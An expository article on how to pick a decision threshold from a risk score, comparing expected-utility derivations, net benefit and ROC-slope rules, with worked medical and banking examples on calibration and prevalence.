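# Choosing a decision threshold from a risk score: utility-based, ROC-based and Bayesian methods compared

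## Risk scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A risk score assigns each case a number that is higher when some event is more likely. Banks score customers for the chance of default, weather services score tomorrow's conditions for the chance of extreme rain, and doctors score patients for the chance of a cancer or a heart attack. Some scores are not probabilities, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood. To decide whether to act on a score, people usually set a decision threshold, which is the predicted risk at or above which they act. For a score that is not a probability, the corresponding value on the score's own scale is called the cut-off.

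People choose the threshold in different ways. Decision theorists derive it from the value of the possible outcomes. Many medical researchers choose it from a curve of error rates, and administrators often set it to fit a budget or a tolerable number of mistakes. Bayesian statisticians add that the risk is an estimate. These approaches can give thresholds that differ severalfold for the same score and patients. Most of the work on the subject is medical, but the arguments mostly apply to other fields too.

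### A probability and a choice of operation

A woman with an ovarian tumour is due for surgery. If the tumour is malignant, she needs an advanced operation. If it is benign, a conservative one is enough, and the larger operation would needlessly expose her to the risk of bowel injury, blood clots and other complications. Her doctors don't know before surgery which it is, but they can use ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability of malignancy from her age, a blood marker and features of the ultrasound scan.

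Suppose the estimate is 20%. If it is trustworthy, about 20 in every 100 women with that estimate have cancer, but this doesn't settle which operation to choose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds for this decision from 5% to 40%. A clinician at the low end would give the woman the advanced operation, while a clinician at the high end would not. They can agree on the probability and still disagree about how many unneeded advanced operations are acceptable for each cancer properly treated. A commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unneeded operations per cancer.

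The threshold depends as much on the action as on the person judging it. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that invasive surgery would typically require a higher risk than referral for a magnetic resonance scan. After weighing the clinical and financial costs of referring more people, NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, set the threshold for urgent referral at a 3% chance of cancer, which would justify few major operations.

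Once someone has fixed a threshold, every case ends in one of four ways. Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX with the 10% threshold to 894 women whose diagnosis surgeons later established:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% or more: act | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Risk below 10%: do not act | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
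| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

"Positive" means only that the rule recommends acting. The two kinds of error are the 164 false positives, women with benign tumours for whom the rule recommended the larger operation, and the 20 false negatives, women whose cancer the rule missed.

Three proportions from this table come up throughout the subject. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event that the rule acts on, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the event that the rule acts on, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Medical papers more often give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the event, here 434 of 894, or 49%.

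Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both conditional on the true diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't know when deciding. The doctor would rather know what share of the women above the threshold have cancer. In this sample it is 414 of 578, or 72%, but that share depends heavily on the prevalence. If only 5% of women had malignant tumours and both rates stayed the same, then out of every thousand women the rule would flag about 48 with cancer and 339 without, and the share would drop to 12%.

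The two rates change with the threshold, so, as Wynants and colleagues put it, there is no such thing as "the" sensitivity of a risk model. They also change with the people tested. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, give the example of a test for Alzheimer's disease. The people who will take it have memory problems, so a false-positive rate measured on healthy volunteers will be badly wrong for them.

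### Good ranking, bad probabilities

A risk score can be good in two separate ways. It discriminates well if cases with the event tend to get higher scores than cases without it, which depends only on the order of the cases. It is calibrated if, among cases given a risk of *p*, a share *p* have the event.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish the two with a thought experiment that divides every ADNEX risk by 100. The results for five imaginary women, with the threshold still at 10%, are as follows.

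| Woman | Original risk | Operation | Risk divided by 100 | Operation | Rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | advanced | 0.9% | conservative | 1 |
| B | 60% | advanced | 0.6% | conservative | 2 |
| C | 35% | advanced | 0.35% | conservative | 3 |
| D | 20% | advanced | 0.2% | conservative | 4 |
| E | 12% | advanced | 0.12% | conservative | 5 |

The order hasn't changed, so neither has any measure that depends only on order. But every decision in the table has flipped, and no woman could now reach 10%, however obvious her cancer.

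Real scores go wrong in the same way, though less severely. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had checked on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham rank patients almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on the usual measure of discrimination, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. But QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. The traditional threshold of 20% would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment with QRISK2 and 206 with NICE Framingham. Much of the difference would be men whose real risk was below 20%.

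American cardiologists replaced one set of risk equations, the pooled cohort equations, with a newer set called PREVENT. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), PREVENT discriminates about as well as the old equations but gives risks 40 to 50% lower for the same patient. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, a study of 50,123 primary care patients, found that switching equations lowered the average estimated ten-year risk from 7.5% to 3.6% and cut the number eligible for statins by 78.2% among those not already taking them. The new guideline also lowered the threshold. About as many American adults should consider a statin at 3% on the new scale as at 5% on the old.

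A risk score's calibration depends on the population and outcome it is used for, so PREVENT is not always better calibrated than the old equations. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* followed a large American cohort and found that the old equations overestimated risk overall. Among people who had not taken statins, though, the old equations came close to the observed risk and PREVENT underestimated it. Since the decision is whether to start a statin, the risk without one is arguably the relevant one. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison...*, tested a version of PREVENT that also counts heart failure on volunteers in the UK Biobank cohort. It overestimated risk, as did the British and European models tested alongside it.

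ADNEX is another example. It ranked the 894 women very well (0.91), but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Refitting a model's scale to local data can correct this sort of error, but it doesn't improve the ranking because the patients stay in the same order.

### Building a ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. It shows only the risk score's ranking ability.

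Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, build an ROC curve from twelve cases, six with the event and six without, that share seven distinct scores. When the cut-off is above every score, the rule acts on nobody, so the curve starts with sensitivity and the false-positive rate both at zero. Lowering the cut-off to the highest score adds one case, which has the event, so sensitivity rises to 1/6 and the false-positive rate stays at zero. The next score adds another case with the event, which raises sensitivity to 2/6. The third adds two cases with the event and one without, which moves the curve to a sensitivity of 4/6 and a false-positive rate of 1/6. The curve ends when the cut-off is low enough that the rule acts on everybody and both rates are 1.

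The area under the curve (AUC), the measure of discrimination used above, equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. The twelve cases form 36 such pairs, and the case with the event scores higher in 28 of them, so the AUC is 0.78.

With large populations it is easier to describe the scores by a formula. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 among cases without the event and mean 1.5 among cases with it, that both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and that the prevalence is 10%. For any cut-off *c*, the two rates are the areas of the two bell curves to the right of *c*:

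false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(*c* − 1.5)

Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Moving *c* from high to low traces the whole curve. The table gives some points on it, with the resulting counts among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the event.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True positives | False positives | Risk of a person exactly at the cut-off |
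|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 76.5% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 31 | 20 | 42.0% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 50 | 60 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 15.9% | 69 | 143 | 13.9% |
| 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 77 | 204 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 93 | 450 | 3.5% |
| −1 | 99.4% | 84.1% | 99 | 757 | 0.8% |

For two normal distributions, the area under the curve is Φ(d/s), where d is the difference in means and s is the square root of the summed variances. Here it is Φ(1.5/√2), or about 0.86, which is respectable for a medical score.

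The last column uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times more probable that score is among cases with the event than among those without it. In this example, the ratio is exp(1.5*x* − 1.125) for a score of *x*. Multiplying it by the odds of the event before the score is known (1 to 9 at a prevalence of 10%) gives the odds afterwards. A score of 1.5 has a likelihood ratio of 3.08, which gives odds of 0.34 and a risk of 25.5%. A score of 0.75, midway between the two means, is equally probable in both groups, so the risk stays at the prevalence.

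The risk at the cut-off is lower than the average risk of the people above it. With a cut-off of 1.5, the rule acts on 110 people, of whom 50 (45%) have the event, but a person who only just qualifies has a risk of 25.5%. Moving the cut-off slightly changes the decision only for people at the margin, so a decision threshold refers to their risk.

Only the last three columns depend on the prevalence. If half the population had the event, the ROC curve would be the same, but a score of 1.5 would mean a risk of about 75%. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order, such as dividing them by 100, also leaves the curve unchanged. Readers therefore cannot work out the risk at a given cut-off from a ROC curve without knowing the prevalence.

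The equal standard deviations also matter. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a ROC curve is concave exactly when a higher score never means a lower risk, and two normal distributions meet that condition only if their spreads are equal. If scores varied more among the sick than among the healthy, both very low and very high scores would point to disease, and a single cut-off would be the wrong rule. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) notes that the pair of normal distributions is a typical assumption, but Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki say that nobody observes it in real life, least of all in small samples. It is useful here because every quantity is known.

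### Leaving the risk as a number

Some decisions need no common threshold. A threshold treats everyone on the same side alike and separates people whose risks are nearly equal but fall on either side of it. A woman who is told only that she is "low risk", because her 30% chance of cancer falls below the threshold, never learns a figure she might have acted on. Wynants and colleagues argue that a calibrated, continuous risk is better when patient and doctor decide together, and they give the example of a couple who have trouble conceiving. Models that estimate the chance of pregnancy are only moderately good at separating couples who will conceive from those who will not. The estimate is still very useful in counselling, because the couple can weigh it against their own hopes and tolerance for treatment.

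This leaves the choice of threshold to the patients. A couple who would try treatment at a 30% chance of success but not at 10% have a threshold somewhere in between, even if they never state it. The predicted chances still need to be well calibrated, because an inflated chance of a live birth gives false hope whether or not anyone sets a threshold.

The argument is weaker where nobody has time to deliberate. Emergency departments have to sort patients quickly, and Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to recommendations make that easier. Guidelines sometimes combine fixed recommendations with deliberation. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, Khan and Eaton's (2026) summary of the new American cholesterol guideline, recommends treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and leaves the decision to a discussion between clinician and patient when the risk is between 3% and 5%.

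### What each kind of rule takes as input

There are many ways to choose a single threshold for a large group of people. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki list ten criteria for biomarkers alone. The most useful way to compare the main families of methods is by what each requires the user to supply.

Maximising expected utility requires a calibrated risk and a judgement of how the harm of acting needlessly compares with the benefit of acting when the event is present. Choosing a point on the ROC curve, such as the one that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate), requires no explicit utilities, only the score distributions for cases with and without the event. Keeping the false-positive rate under a ceiling requires that ceiling and the scores of cases without the event. A clinic with 200 scanning slots needs only its patients' scores to select the 200 highest, without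 knowing any patient's outcome.

The remaining approaches apply when the risk itself is uncertain. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown risk or over the parameters of the model behind it. They update the prior with data and then also need utilities to reach a decision. Someone unwilling to commit to a prior can use minimax regret instead, which requires utilities and a range of risks they consider possible. Regret is the utility a decision loses compared with the best decision if the true risk were known, and minimax regret chooses the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

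## The threshold that maximises expected utility: proof and conditions

Setting a threshold by expected utility first requires a value for each of the four possible outcomes. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) assigns these values for prostate biopsy, where the event is high-grade cancer and the best outcome has a utility of 1.

| | High-grade cancer | No high-grade cancer |
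|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| No biopsy | 0.35 | 1 |

An unneeded biopsy is uncomfortable and may cause an infection, so it lowers utility by 0.05. If a biopsy finds cancer, the man still faces surgery or radiotherapy, so his utility is only 0.80, compared with 0.35 for a missed cancer.

### From four utilities to one threshold

The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For a man whose risk of high-grade cancer is *p*, the two expected utilities are:

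biopsy: 0.80*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*)

no biopsy: 0.35*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.45*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*). The 0.45 is the benefit *B* of acting on a man with cancer (0.80 − 0.35), and the 0.05 is the harm *H* of acting on a man without it (1 − 0.95). In general, acting is better when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

and the two sides are equal at the threshold

*t* = *H*/(*H* + *B*).

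For the biopsy, *t* is 0.05/0.50, or 10%, and at that risk the two actions have the same expected utility. A group's expected utility is the sum of its members' expected utilities, so choosing the better action for each man also gives the highest total.

The gain from acting on a case, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, equals (*H* + *B*)(*p* − *t*), so a wrong decision loses little expected utility when the person's risk is close to the threshold. For example, a biopsy gains 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 for a man with a 30% risk, but only 0.005 for a man with an 11% risk.

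According to Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the first derivation of this threshold appears to be by Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, in articles of 1975 and 1980. They wanted the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it again for machine learning, using costs instead of utilities. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of predicting *i* when the truth is *j*, and 1 stands for the event, then

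*t* = [*c*(1,0) − *c*(0,0)] / [*c*(1,0) − *c*(0,0) + *c*(0,1) − *c*(1,1)].

The first difference is *H* and the second, *c*(0,1) − *c*(1,1), is *B*. Elkan requires both to be positive, so a wrong prediction is always worse than a right one. If *H* were negative, acting would help even people without the event, so one should act on everybody.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used set of German loan data came with a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 for lending to one who defaults, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan calls this cost matrix erroneous because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the customer is. The matrix misstates the bank's profits but still leads to the right decisions, because the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between the two actions for the same kind of customer.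 It makes *H* 1 and *B* 5, so the bank should refuse loans at a default risk of 1/6 or above. Correct cash flows (a gain of 1 on a repaid loan, a loss of 5 on a default, nothing on a refusal) give the same *H* and *B*. Counting the lost profit twice, once as a gain from lending and again as a cost of refusing, would lead to some wrong decisions, because it would make *H* 2 and raise the threshold to 2/7.

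The proof assumes that the risks are calibrated, there are only two actions, each case can be decided separately, *H* and *B* are the same for everyone, and *B* includes any effect that acting has on whether the predicted event occurs.

### The threshold as an exchange rate

Rearranging the formula gives *t*/(1 − *t*) = *H*/*B*, where the left side is the threshold expressed as odds. A threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the benefit of one true positive equals the harm of nine false positives. The ratio is easy to invert by mistake. The biopsy article prints it inverted, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Taken literally, its formula would give a threshold of 90%.

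When the threshold is low, a small change in it greatly changes how many false positives a true positive is worth. At a threshold of 20%, a true positive is worth four false positives, and at 5% it is worth 19. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the event is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not.

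Doctors may find it easier to think in numbers of patients. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking a urologist how many men they would biopsy to find one high-grade cancer. A urologist who answers "no more than ten" would accept up to nine unneeded biopsies for each cancer found, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

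This answer has to apply to men whose risk is right at the threshold, not to the average man who has a biopsy. In the previous section's example, 100 of the 1,000 people with normally distributed scores have the event. A doctor who lowered the cut-off until only one in ten people above it had the event would act on all 1,000, including people whose risk is below 1%. A doctor who acted only on people with a risk of at least 10% would act on 281, of whom 77 (27%) have the event.

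### A treatment that only partly works

When a doctor considers a biopsy, the cancer is either there or not. A preventive treatment is different because it changes the chance of the event. Suppose that a heart attack costs 1 unit of utility, that a drug removes a quarter of anyone's risk of having one, and that its side effects and inconvenience cost everyone who takes it 0.02. For someone whose risk without the drug is *p*, the expected losses are:

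without the drug: *p*

with the drug: 0.75*p* + 0.02

The drug is worth taking when 0.25*p* is more than 0.02, so the threshold is 0.02/0.25, or 8%.

The general formula gives the same answer if the event is defined as a heart attack that the person would have without the drug. For people who would not have one, the drug's only effect is its burden, so *H* is 0.02. People who would have one lose 1 without the drug. With it, they still have a heart attack with probability 0.75 and also bear the burden, so their expected loss is 0.75 + 0.02 = 0.77. *B* is therefore 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, and *t* is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.23), again 8%.

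Mishra and colleagues define *B* as the benefit after side effects and costs, because people who would have a heart attack bear the side effects too. Using 0.25 for *B* leaves out those side effects and lowers the threshold from 8% to 7.4%. Assuming that the drug prevents every heart attack is a worse mistake. It raises *B* to 0.98 and lowers the threshold to 2%, so everyone with a risk between 2% and 8% would take a drug that does them more harm than good on average.

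The risk compared with the threshold must also be the risk without treatment. Under the 8% threshold, someone with an untreated risk of 10% should take the drug, which would lower the risk to 7.5%. But a model developed on data from people who were mostly taking the drug already might predict 7.5% for this person, and a doctor using that prediction would withhold the drug. This is why it matters how well the PREVENT equations performed among people who had not taken statins.

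If the drug removes a quarter of the risk for some people and a tenth for others, no single threshold suits both groups. Treatment is worthwhile in the second group only when the risk is at least 0.02/0.10, or 20%. One could instead predict each person's risk with and without the drug and treat when the difference exceeds 0.02. Dominitz and Manski avoid the issue by assuming that treatment affects how severe the illness is but not whether it occurs. That assumption fits a tumour that is already present better than a heart attack in the next ten years.

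### Net benefit

The same utilities can be used to compare whole decision rules. Compared with acting on nobody, a rule gains *B* for each true positive and loses *H* for each false positive, and makes no difference to anyone else. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives per person in the population, the rule gains TP × *B* − FP × *H* per person. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace this quantity back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed it in the nineteenth century as a measure of the usefulness of predictions. Dividing it by *B* gives the net benefit:

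net benefit = TP − FP × *H*/*B* = TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Vickers and Elkin introduced this measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They reasoned that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs false positives against false negatives. A researcher can therefore calculate net benefit from a threshold and a set of patients with known outcomes, without specifying all four utilities.

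The two calculations agree on the biopsy data. With the utilities in the first table, biopsying every man gave an expected utility of 0.9161 and biopsying none gave 0.8529. Dividing the difference by *B*, 0.45, gives 0.140. These figures imply that 22.6% of the men had high-grade cancer, so the net benefit of biopsying everyone is 0.226 − 0.774/9, which is also 0.140. This net benefit is equivalent to finding 14 high-grade cancers per 100 men with no unneeded biopsies.

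Vickers and colleagues use net benefit to judge an imaginary blood marker. Of 100 men, 25 have high-grade cancer. Using the marker, doctors would biopsy 72 men and find 22 of the cancers. Compared with biopsying everyone, this would avoid 25 unneeded biopsies but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men and the marker has 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so the marker is slightly worse. At 20%, a false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive instead of a ninth, and the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.3 for biopsying everyone.

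The weight on false positives has to be calculated from the same *H* and *B* as the threshold in use. The next table gives the net benefit, in true positives per 1,000, for the 1,000 people with normally distributed scores, using two weights.

| Cut-off | Risk at the cut-off | Net benefit if *H*/*B* = 1/9 (*t* = 10%) | Net benefit if *H*/*B* = 1/3 (*t* = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.5% | 6.5 | 6.3 |
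| 2 | 42.0% | 28.6 | 24.0 |
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 43.3 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 13.9% | 53.3 | 21.5 |
| 0.75 | 10.0% | 54.7 | 9.3 |
| 0 | 3.5% | 43.3 | −56.7 |
| −1 | 0.8% | 15.2 | −153.0 |

Each column peaks where the risk at the cut-off is closest to *t*. If *H*/*B* is really 1/9 but a hospital acts at a risk of about 25%, it loses the equivalent of 11 true positives per 1,000 people. If its analysts derive their weight from the hospital's threshold instead of from the utilities, they will use 1/3, look at the last column and wrongly conclude that the hospital has chosen the best cut-off.

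The biopsy data show the same problem. At a threshold of 25%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of −0.03, compared with 0 for biopsying nobody, yet its expected utility is much higher. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of the action.

### More than two actions, and cases that affect each other

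Doctors can often order another test before deciding on treatment. Pauker and Kassirer's second article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), therefore replaces the single threshold with two. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and follow the result in between.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the lower and upper thresholds can both be calculated from the original threshold and the test's accuracy. Suppose *t* is 10% and a harmless, free scan detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. A positive result is nine times as probable in someone with cancer as in someone without it, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by nine. The lower threshold is 1.2%, the risk that a positive result would raise to exactly 10%. A negative result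 divides the odds by nine, so the upper threshold is 50%, the risk that a negative result would lower to exactly 10%. Someone with a 15% risk would be treated immediately under the single threshold, but should have the scan first. A scan with costs or risks of its own would be worthwhile over a narrower range.

The proof also adds up the gains from separate cases, which is valid only if acting on one leaves the risks and utilities of the others unchanged. Vaccinating one person lowers their neighbours' risk, so *B* calculated from the vaccinated person's health alone is too small and the threshold is too high. If every extra biopsy lengthens the waiting list for men who have cancer, an *H* that ignores this delay is too small and the threshold is too low. A clinic with 200 scanning slots and 300 patients above the threshold cannot follow the rule.

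The outcomes may be correlated. Two brothers may share an inherited risk of prostate cancer, but the expected utility of a decision about both is still the sum of the two expected utilities. But if one brother has his biopsy first, the result should change the estimate of the other's risk.

### Utilities that differ from case to case

*H* and *B* often depend on more than whether the event occurs. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment of *x* dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses *x* dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of *x*. *B* is therefore 20 + *x* and *H* is 20 + 0.02*x*, so the threshold depends on the size of the payment.

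| Payment | *H* | *B* | Refuse if the risk of fraud is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20.20 | $30 | 40.2% |
| $100 | $22 | $120 | 15.5% |
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,020 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | $220 | $10,020 | 2.1% |

If the bank used a 10% threshold for every payment, it would approve a $1,000 payment with a 6% risk of fraud. Approving this payment loses $41.20 on average and refusing it loses $17.60, so the 10% threshold costs the bank an extra $23.60 on average.

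If the bank could see only the fraud score and not the amount, it would have to use one threshold for all payments, and it should calculate that threshold from the average *H* and the average *B*. Suppose half the payments are for $10 and half for $1,000, and that the amount is unrelated to fraud. The average *H* is $30.10 and the average *B* is $525, which gives a threshold of 5.4%. Averaging the separate thresholds for the two amounts would give 22%, which is far too high because it ignores how much more money is at stake in the larger payments.

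In medicine, the features that raise a patient's risk may also change the value of treatment. Old age raises the risk of a heart attack, but an older patient may have fewer years to gain by avoiding one. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the case in which probabilities and utilities are related from Pauker and Kassirer's original model, in which they are independent. Dominitz and Manski allow a separate threshold for every combination of patient characteristics. They note that medical guidelines conventionally use one threshold for everybody. When the true risks and utilities are known, the best policy is to group patients by their characteristics and apply each group's own threshold.

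### Scores that are not calibrated

The *p* in the proof is the true share of people with that score who have the event. Suppose a model predicts twice everyone's true risk, and doctors use it with the 8% threshold for the heart drug. A person with a true risk of 5% gets a prediction of 10% and takes the drug, which loses 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 in expected utility. Someone with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 20% and also takes the drug, but loses nothing because their true risk is above the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. Miscalibration reduces expected utility only when it changes the decision, and the loss is then *H* + *B* times the distance between *t* and the true risk at that score.

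These losses can make a model worse than no model. Hoessly shows that net benefit is positive exactly when the share of events among the people acted on is greater than *t*. A model that overestimates risk brings low-risk people into this group and can push the share below *t*, so that acting on nobody would be better. Using a model is better than acting on everybody exactly when the share of events among the people left alone is below *t*. A model that underestimates risk can push that share above *t*.

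The remedy follows from the original proof. Let *c*(*s*) be the true share of events among people with score *s*. If we know only a person's score, the expected gain from acting is (*H* + *B*)(*c*(*s*) − *t*), so we should act when *c*(*s*) is at least *t*. Recalibration replaces each score *s* with *c*(*s*). Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating, then acting when the recalibrated score is at least *t*, is at least as good as any other rule that uses only the score.

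If *c*(*s*) never falls as the score rises, one can leave the scores unchanged and move the cut-off to the point where *c*(*s*) reaches *t*. For the model that doubles every risk, the cut-off is 16%. For the ADNEX predictions divided by 100 in the previous section, a cut-off of 0.1% gives every woman the same operation as a 10% threshold on the original scale. The two methods give the same decisions and take about the same work, since finding the right cut-off also requires estimating *c*(*s*).

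Machine-learning researchers have both recalibrated the risks and moved the cut-off. Elkan recommends moving the cut-off for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to rank cases correctly but predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, report that the two approaches are exactly equivalent when the recalibration uses isotonic regression, a common method that fits a curve that never falls. Applying *t* to the recalibrated risks then gives the same decisions as using the original scores' ROC curve to choose the cut-off for the same costs.

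For a single decision, the predictions need to be accurate only around the threshold. Mishra and colleagues prove that a score that rises with the true risk is calibrated at *t* if and only if no order-preserving rescaling can improve its net benefit. They suggest plotting the net benefit at every cut-off while keeping the weight fixed, as in each column of the net benefit table above. The gap between the curve's peak and its height at *t* estimates the net benefit lost to miscalibration.

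Recalibration is more flexible than moving the cut-off. Once the scores are calibrated across the whole scale, patients with different values of *H* and *B* can each have their own threshold, whereas an adjusted cut-off is correct for only one threshold. Recalibration also works when no single cut-off would, such as when both very low and very high scores indicate disease.

Neither method can distinguish between people with the same score. Suppose a calibrated model gives a group of people a risk of 10%, but half of them have a risk of 2% and the other half 18%. With the 8% threshold, all of them take the heart drug, and those at 2% lose 0.015 each on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this error grouping loss. Reducing it requires more information about each person or a better model.

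### Why the threshold does not depend on prevalence

*H* is the harm to one person without the event, and *B* is the benefit to one person with it. Neither depends on how many such people there are, so prevalence does not appear in the formula for *t*. A man with a 10% risk of cancer has the same chances of benefit and harm from a biopsy whether he is in a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer or in a screening programme where one in a hundred does.

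Prevalence does change the risk that a given score implies. Elkan proves a formula for updating predictions to a new prevalence, on the assumption that scores are distributed as before among people with the event and among people without it. In terms of odds, one multiplies a person's old odds by the new odds of the event in the population and divides by the old ones. For the normally distributed scores used above, the threshold stays at 10% but the cut-off moves a long way:

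| Prevalence | Threshold | Cut-off where the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.35 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.71 |

If a hospital took the cut-off of 0.75 from a population with a prevalence of 10% and used it where the prevalence was 50%, it would act only on people with a risk of at least 50%. It would in effect treat a missed case as no worse than a needless treatment, although nobody had decided to weigh them that way.

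Without a score, the best estimate of everyone's risk is the prevalence. It is then better to act on everybody if the prevalence is above *t* and on nobody if it is below. High-grade cancer was present in 22.6% of the men, so at a threshold of 10% biopsying all of them was better than biopsying none.

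## Points on the ROC curve and the costs they assume

Many researchers choose a cut-off without assigning any utilities. They measure a marker in patients whose diagnosis they know, draw the ROC curve and pick a point on it by a rule, such as taking the point closest to the top-left corner. But the cut-off a rule gives is best only for a particular ratio of *H* to *B*. Working out that ratio shows how someone would have to weigh the two errors for the rule to be right.

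### The slope of the curve

Write π for the prevalence. Compared with acting on nobody, a cut-off gains per person, on average,

π × sensitivity × *B* − (1 − π) × false-positive rate × *H*.

Lowering the cut-off a little raises both rates. This is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit, π*B* times the rise in sensitivity, is larger than the extra harm, (1 − π)*H* times the rise in the false-positive rate. At the best cut-off the two are equal. The rise in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-positive rate is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best point is where

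slope = ((1 − π)/π) × (*H*/*B*).

Lowering the cut-off from *c* to just below it adds only people with scores close to *c*. Sensitivity rises in proportion to how common those scores are among people with the event, and the false-positive rate rises in proportion to how common they are among people without it. The slope of the ROC curve at any point is therefore the likelihood ratio of the score there. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) proves that the best cut-off is unique if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score.

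The odds of the event for a person with a given score are the score's likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds in the population, π/(1 − π). At the best cut-off these odds equal *H*/*B*, so the person's risk is *t*. The slope condition is therefore the expected-utility threshold, written for raw scores instead of calibrated risks.

In the example with normally distributed scores and a prevalence of 10%, suppose that a false positive does a quarter as much harm as a true positive does good. The threshold is then 20%, and the required slope is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. The likelihood ratio, exp(1.5*x* − 1.125), reaches 2.25 at a score of 1.29. The best rule is to act on people who score at least 1.29, which gives a sensitivity of 58% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

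Because the condition uses only the order of the scores, it works even when the predicted risks are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues searched for the ADNEX cut-off with the lowest expected cost, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded operation. The best cut-off would have been 10% if the risks had been perfectly calibrated. They found 6%, which makes sense because the model underestimated these women's risks.

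The best point moves along the curve when the prevalence changes. An appendix from the US National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* describes a hypothetical slow-growing cancer. Early detection adds half a year of life, while a false positive takes away 0.05 years because the people screened tolerate surgery badly. If 10% of them have the cancer, the required slope is 0.9, and the best point on the appendix's illustrative curve has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 17%. If 1% have it, the required slope is 9.9, and the best point has a sensitivity of 42% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

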